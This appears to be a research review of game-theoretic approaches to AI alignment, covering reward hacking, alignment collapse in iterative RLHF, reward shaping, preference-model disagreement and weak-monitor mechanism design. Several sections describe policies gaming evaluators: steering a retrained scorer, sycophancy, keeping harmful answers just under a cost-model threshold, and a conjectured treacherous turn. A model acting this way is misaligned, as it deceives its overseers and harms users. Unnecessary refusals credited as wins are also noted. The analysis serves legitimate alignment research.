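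On 400 newer programming problems, the adaptive solver submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% under yes/no rewards. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the designer's values. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the values need recalibrating for new kinds of problem. Each main result comes from a single training run, and they note that they could do only a few. They also note that programming gives unusually clear feedback and that real systems of agents are more complicated.

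They also propose, but haven't tested, a safeguard against an auditor that fails to flag mistakes. A separate judge would review every flagged answer and a random share of the rest, and the solver and the auditor could both lose reward for a mistake the auditor missed. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and never errs, a cheat worth 1 lowers the solver's expected reward when the penalty for being caught exceeds 20, even if the auditor flags nothing. The penalty for missed mistakes would also give the auditor a reason to keep checking after the solver became reliable.

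### Measured and unmeasured work

Splitting the work doesn't help with harm that neither agent's reward measures. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem and showed that when an employer rewards some tasks and can't measure others, workers shift effort towards the measured ones. One of their remedies was to separate the jobs, with strong incentives for easily measured work and weak ones for the rest. DESTA separates the jobs but gives both agents strong incentives to raise a measured score.

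Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. The designer gives quality $i$ a true weight of $w_i$, and the evaluation gives each measured quality a reward weight of $r_i$. The agent behaves as if the weights were

$$\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i \;\text{ if measured},\qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \;\text{ if unmeasured}$$

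where $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goals, drives its behaviour.

Suppose usefulness and safety both have a true weight of 1, but the evaluation measures only usefulness, also with a weight of 1. At $\lambda=0.5$, the agent gives usefulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into usefulness and 20% into safety, while the designer would want an even split. At $\lambda=0.9$, only 1% goes into safety.

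Wang and Huang prove that the agent always puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, but their proof supports this only when the evaluation leaves out something valuable. An evaluation that added up every quality using the designer's own weights would report a single number and cause no distortion.

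They also predict which qualities an agent will neglect, using the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight. They state that a measured quality gets too little effort if this ratio is below 1. This is wrong as stated, because effort depends on how the weights compare with one another. If the reward for usefulness in the example falls to 0.9, the ratio for usefulness is 0.95, yet usefulness still gets 78% of the effort instead of half.

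| Claim | Status in the paper | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agents neglect unmeasured qualities | Proved | True if the score omits something valuable |
| A ratio above or below 1 shows too much or too little effort | Presented as proved | False in general |
| The measured share of qualities falls towards zero as agents get more tools | Proved | True if pairs of tools create new qualities and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs |
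| Reward hacking worsens as that share falls | Presented as proved | Not shown, as the first result says only that distortion exists |
| Better measurement and better internal goals reinforce each other | Stated as a corollary | Intuition only |
| Above some level of capability, agents start to undermine the evaluation | **Conjecture** | Partial argument |
| Greater capability can then leave the designer worse off | **Conjecture** | Depends on the previous one |

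For example, if every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. A safety agent trained on those checks would have the same gaps.

In their conjectures, Wang and Huang argue that it becomes worthwhile for an agent to spend effort making its work harder to evaluate once further effort on the task brings diminishing returns. They compare this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. The argument depends on the advantage of manipulation continuing to grow with capability. They haven't proved this in general, and they report no experiments.

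## Leader and follower: policies that shape the model that scores them

A policy can distort its own evaluation without trying to. Developers who train a chatbot in rounds usually collect labels on its latest answers and retrain the scoring model on them, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF. The chatbot's answers therefore affect both its current score and the scoring model used in the next round.

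A *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, describes this kind of dependence. The *leader* commits to a choice $x$, and the *follower* sees it and plays a best response $y^*(x)$. The leader's problem has two levels:

$$\max_x\; f\big(x,\,y^*(x)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\; g(x,y)$$

The inner level computes how the follower would respond to each choice the leader could make. The outer level selects the choice that leads to the best outcome for the leader. Moving first can be an advantage, as it would be for the auditor in the inspection game if the auditor could commit to a rate of checking.

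### Who leads

Researchers disagree about which side of training is the leader. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the policy as the leader because the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the designer as the leader because the designer fixes a reward that the policy then maximizes.

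Either the policy or the reward model can be described as the leader, since each shapes the next version of the other. The leader is the side whose training accounts for the other's response. In ordinary training, neither side's does. The policy maximizes the current reward model's score as if that model would never change, and the reward model fits the latest labels regardless of how the policy will exploit it.

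Two other papers use the order of moves for different purposes. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a game between two policies to look for a scorer's mistakes. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a human who commits to reward rules before knowing what the agents want.

| Work | Leader | Follower | Does the scoring model learn during the game? |
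|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Reward model | **Yes**, from the policy's answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Designer who chooses the reward | Policy | No |
| Formenti and colleagues | Policy that writes the first answer | Policy that writes the second answer | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Human who sets the reward rules | Agents with unknown preferences | No |

Most of this work concerns reward models in general. The same formulas apply to a cost model, but retraining one is harder. If 1% of a policy's answers are harmful, a thousand new labels include only about ten examples of harm, and a policy that refuses every risky request produces none. The cost model may then get worse at recognizing harm when the policy looks safest. The adversarial prompts in Safe RLHF helped provide the missing examples.

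Good average accuracy is also less reassuring in a cost model than in a reward model, because a cost model that misses one kind of dangerous answer can do a lot of damage, while a reward model that overrates a few dull answers does little.

### The two parts of the policy's gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's expected score minus the KL penalty, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is where the reward model ends up after retraining on that policy's answers. A policy that leads should maximize $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. Since $\theta$ appears twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

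$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{raise today's score}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steer the reward model}}$$

Ordinary training follows only the first term. The second, *parameter steering*, measures how a change in the policy would affect its score by changing the reward model.

To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the reward model's training loss. Retraining stops where the slope of $L$ with respect to $\phi$ is zero. If $\theta$ changes a little, $\phi^*$ has to move so that the slope stays at zero:

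$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi^2}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}=0
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

The reward model moves further when the new answers pull on it harder, and less when its loss curves steeply around the present fit.

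Gauthier and colleagues show that this is the same as ordinary training with a different reward. Each answer's reward is its current score plus a bonus for how far training on that answer would shift the reward model in the direction that raises the policy's average score.

For example, suppose a reward model can't tell careful footnotes from invented ones. It gives every footnoted answer the same score, the average true quality of the footnoted answers in its latest data. If half are careful (quality 1) and half invented (quality 0), both kinds score 0.5, so ordinary training doesn't favor the careful ones. But each careful answer raises the shared score by an amount proportional to $1-0.5$, and each invented one lowers it by the same amount. Adding a bonus of $0.5$ for careful answers and $-0.5$ for invented ones gives them effective rewards of 1 and 0, their true qualities.

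### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, the developer retrains on the resulting answers, and the policy's true quality falls or stays low. They say it happens because ordinary training leaves out the steering term.

The effect of retraining a reward model on answers from the policy it scores is described in two ways. In one account, retraining on exploitative answers reinforces the reward model's errors. That is puzzling if the labels are accurate, because labels on overrated answers should lower their scores. In the other, retraining corrects the error, but by then the policy has moved on to answers that were never in the reward model's labelled data.

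Mathematical analysis of a simple case shows how retraining can fail even with perfect labels. The policy outputs a list of numbers, and the reward model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The policy's best response is a list proportional to the weights, so every new training example lies in the direction the weights already point. Retraining can therefore scale the weights up or down but can't change their direction. The policy settles past the best point along that direction.

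In a simulation of a similar case, the policy chose 50 numbers, but only the first three mattered. True utility peaked at 10 when those three were each 2 and the rest were zero. Under ordinary training, the policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers, which kept predicted reward high while true utility fell. In a second simulation, with ten numbers and a small neural network as the reward model, the policy approached the ideal and then drifted away. This pattern held across five random seeds.

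### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed correction, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds the steering term back with a weight $\gamma$. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter in the reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. They drop the matrix and consider only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. If $r$ is the predicted reward and $U$ the true utility, the correction becomes

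$$-\gamma\,(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

This lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. In both simulations, the corrected policy ended up close to the ideal.

But the formula contains $U$, which is what the reward model is supposed to estimate. If we write $k$ for $\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$, the corrected reward is

$$r-k\,(r-U)=(1-k)\,r+k\,U$$

The correction therefore mixes the true utility into the reward. In the first simulation, $k$ is 1.2 at the ideal answer, so the policy there maximizes 1.2 times the true utility minus 0.2 times the predicted reward, with a small penalty for large numbers. The policy finds the ideal answer, as expected when it is trained on the true utility.

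Two simpler remedies also worked in the second simulation. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past training data let ordinary training approach the ideal, though increasing the stored data from 1 example to 500 didn't reliably help. So ignoring the steering term causes collapse only when the reward model is also too small or forgets too much.

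The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature condition 81 times during one run of the second simulation, and it failed every time. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions.

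### Results with Llama-3.2-1B

In a language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight short answers to one prompt, the training program picked the highest-scoring one, and the model learned to imitate it. The program then updated the final layer of the reward model by comparing that answer with a reference answer. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B stood in for the human raters.

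They tested two versions of the correction. The *relaxed* version queries the stand-in rater about every candidate. The *lookahead* version estimates the reward model's error from how its scores changed at its last update, so it can choose an answer without the rater. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

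| First model against second | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First model's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead version is the only one a developer could use without labelling every candidate, and its advantage is small. If the two models were equally good, the lookahead model would win by at least this much about 3% of the time, and one of the two would win by at least this much about 6% of the time. These percentages account only for chance in which questions were chosen. Each model was trained only once, and another run might have given a different result.

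The relaxed version's larger advantage may come mostly from staying near the policy's starting point rather than from foresight. The stand-in rater scored answers by how probable their words were under the original Llama model, and favouring probable answers limits how far the policy moves, much as a KL penalty does. The comparisons don't include the untrained model, so they can't show whether the correction improved the answers or only limited the damage from training.

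Some wins may also come from declining to answer. In the examples Gauthier and colleagues print, the relaxed model wouldn't say which vaccines permanently modify DNA, although the right answer is that none of the common ones do. The judge was told to penalize false statements but was told nothing about unnecessary refusals. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed near 49% for all three models, so the correction did not obviously harm their knowledge.

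### When foresight works against safety

Gauthier and colleagues describe a foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting. But they note that the steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overestimating them, and they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer this way. Whether foresight helps depends on the labels and on how the developer uses the scores.

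The argument for foresight is good in one case, when the reward model fits accurate labels on the policy's own answers by minimizing squared error and can shift all its scores up or down together. After retraining, its errors must average zero, because otherwise a shift would reduce the loss. The policy's average score then equals its average true utility, so a policy that anticipates retraining maximizes true utility, apart from the KL penalty. The footnote example works for this reason.

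By the same argument, the policy maximizes the average label even if the labels are wrong. A policy that anticipates retraining would then search for answers that fool the raters. The lookahead correction could make this worse, because it favours answers whose scores have recently risen, including those whose scores rose because raters believed a falsehood.

Accurate labels aren't enough if the developer uses a cost model to accept or reject answers. Suppose the cost model can't tell safe answers from harmful ones when they open with a warning. It gives all such answers the same estimate, which is the share of them that were harmful in its latest training data, and the developer rejects any answer with an estimate above 50%. An accepted answer earns a reward of 3 if it is harmful and 1 if it is safe, and a rejected answer earns 0.

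A policy without foresight switches entirely to harmful answers and earns 3 per answer until the next retraining, when the cost model starts rejecting them all. A policy with foresight makes only 49% of these answers harmful. The cost model's estimate stays at 49%, so every answer passes and the policy earns about 2 per answer indefinitely. The harm continues because the policy has foresight, even though every label in this example is correct.

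The relaxed correction would discourage this, since it penalizes each harmful answer that the cost model scores too low. But it requires a reliable label for every candidate, and a developer with those labels could use them instead of the cost model. None of the experiments trained a policy on the exact steering term with fallible labels, so they don't show how often a foresighted policy would steer the scorer in its own favour.

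### The designer as leader

If the designer leads and the reward stays fixed, the policy can't influence the reward. Wang and colleagues start from a learned reward that represents what a user wants and ask whether the designer should train the policy on that reward or a different one. They show that a different one is often better, because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model's behavior.

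In their example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$, training with those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, for an average value to the user of 1.23. If the designer instead assigns rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

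An even larger reward would give more neutral answers, but it would also increase the damage from any mistake in the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound $B$. To see why this limits exploitation, take an answer that the starting model gives with probability $p$. Even if it gets the full reward and every other answer gets nothing, its new probability is only

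$$\frac{p\,e^{B/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{B/\beta}}$$

An exploit that appears once in a thousand answers can rise to at most 2% of answers when $B/\beta$ is 3, 52% when it is 7, and 96% when it is 10. A loose bound therefore offers little protection.

A tight bound also limits how far training can suppress harm. If 90% of a starting model's answers to some prompt are harmful, no reward with $B/\beta=3$ can bring that share below about 31%. The formula is the same for a rare good answer and a rare exploit, so the designer can't tell the two effects apart in advance.

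Within the bound, the best reward gives $B$ to answers worth more than a threshold and 0 to those worth less. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy achieves, because making an answer more likely raises the average only if that answer is better than average. The designer can estimate the threshold for each prompt by sampling answers from the starting model, without retraining.

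This rule can suit helpfulness better than safety. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are dangerous 90% of the time, mildly harmful 9% and safe 1%, and these answers have values of 0, 0.5 and 1. With $B/\beta=3$, the best policy has an average value of 0.38, so a mildly harmful answer is above the threshold and gets the same full reward as a safe one. The policy then gives mildly harmful answers 62% of the time and safe ones 7%. This policy maximizes average safety, but a designer who considers mild harm unacceptable would want a different rule.

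The threshold also changes which errors in the learned reward matter. An overrated answer gets no more than $B$, so the policy has no incentive to push scores further above the threshold. But a tiny error that moves a harmful answer from just below the threshold to just above it earns the policy the full $B$. And like a fixed safety filter, a fixed reward isn't updated when the policy finds its mistakes.

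Wang and colleagues tested the method by steering models at inference time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against every alternative. This figure combines wins and ties, so it doesn't show how often the method's answers were better.

### Searching for the scorer's mistakes

In an October 2026 paper, Formenti and colleagues use optimisation pressure to find errors before a policy in training exploits them. They train five *preference models*, each estimating the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. The five learn from separate data, so they tend to disagree where that data gives little guidance.

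A leader and a follower, both language models, then search for disagreement. The leader writes an answer to a prompt. The follower sees it and writes a second answer, chosen to make the five models' predictions differ as much as possible. The leader learns to write answers for which this is difficult:

$$\min_{\text{leader}}\;\max_{\text{follower}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{variance of the five predictions}\big]$$

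KL penalties keep the leader and the follower close to their starting models. A follower trained against a fixed leader could learn tricks that work only on that leader's habits. On a standard test, it followed instructions less accurately than a follower trained against a leader that was also being trained.

Disagreement among the five models was a moderately useful warning sign. Their average prediction matched the reference rater 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they agreed most, but only 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. The reference rater was another AI model, so a mismatch is a departure from its judgement and not necessarily from a person's.

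Formenti and colleagues then flagged any comparison with at least as much disagreement as the top 10% from the untrained pair. Training raised the share of comparisons that were flagged to 33.7%, and the share that were both flagged and wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%.

A developer with a limited labelling budget should be more cautious about this gain. The trained pair produced more flagged errors mainly because it produced far more flagged comparisons. Only 29.7% of its flagged comparisons were errors, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained pair. Its comparisons were also wrong less often overall (19.4% against 34.3%). Since generating answers is cheap and human labels are expensive, it might be better to generate more answers with the untrained pair and label only those with the most disagreement.

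The search also can't find mistakes that all five models share. If all five cost models accept a dangerous answer because it opens with a refusal, the follower gets no reward for finding it, because the models agree. Such a search is therefore better at finding borderline harm than mistakes they all share. Formenti and colleagues didn't retrain the preference models on the errors they found, and they acknowledge that the benefit of doing so hasn't been established.

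### Coupled rewards

Bergemann and colleagues ask what a human can achieve by committing to the right reward rules when the agents' preferences are unknown. In one of their examples, two agents know the correct number $\theta$ and each reports a number. The human wants both to report $\theta$, but agent 1 prefers $\theta+b_1$ and agent 2 prefers $\theta+b_2$. The human doesn't know the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, only a formula that links them. Under this formula, the biases have opposite signs unless both are zero.

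The human *couples* the rewards by making each agent's reward depend on the difference between the two reports. In the simplest case, $b_2=-b_1$, the general rule reduces to a penalty on disagreement. Suppose the correct number is 10, the biases are +1 and −1, and each agent loses 4.5 times the squared difference between the reports. Without the penalty, they would report 11 and 9. With the penalty, their best responses to each other are 10.1 and 9.9, and a stronger penalty would bring both reports as close to 10 as the human wants.

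The penalty for disagreement reduces bias mainly because the two agents are assumed to have opposite biases. With biases of +1 and −0.5, it would lead them to report about 10.3 and 10.2, near the average of what they want. If both had a bias of +1, they would both report 11 and incur no penalty. Two safety judges trained on similar data probably share many biases, which rewarding agreement would not correct. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not follow a known formula and leave the best coupling for that case as an open problem.

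### Choosing rewards through a weak monitor

In another example, a weak monitor sets the reward for a stronger agent. The agent sees the correct number $\theta$, between 0 and 1, and has a bias $b$. The monitor can't see $\theta$ but knows $b$ exactly, perhaps from reading the agent's reasoning, and has its own bias $w$. If the human lets the monitor choose any reward, the monitor cancels the agent's bias and substitutes its own, so the agent reports $\theta+w$.

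Giving the monitor more control isn't always better for the human. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the agent's is 0.3 with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. If the monitor can only approve or reject the agent, it always approves, and the human's expected squared error is $0.09p$. If it can set any reward, the error is 0.01 regardless of $p$. Approval alone is best when $p$ is below about 9%, and full control is best when $p$ is above about 12%. In between, it is best to let the monitor restrict which numbers the agent may report.

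The human can do better still by offering the monitor a fixed menu of rewards, one for each possible value of the agent's bias. If the monitor picks the reward that matches the agent's bias, the agent reports exactly $\theta$. If it picks a different one to serve its own bias, the agent sometimes prefers an extreme report, such as 1.8, which the monitor dislikes far more than the truth. With biases of 0.3 for the agent and 0.1 for the monitor, an honest choice gives the monitor an expected squared error of 0.01. Understating the agent's bias by 0.1 would give the monitor exactly the report it wants 90% of the time, but the extreme report in the other 10% would raise its expected squared error to about 0.056. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is the monitor's best choice for any bias up to a limit that the human knows.

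The guarantee requires the monitor to read the agent's bias perfectly. If the monitor reads 0.3 as 0.2 by mistake, the agent still makes the extreme report 10% of the time. The menu deters dishonesty through the threat of an outcome that is also bad for the human. That is tolerable when the outcome is a wrong number, but not when the extreme action is deleting a hospital's records.
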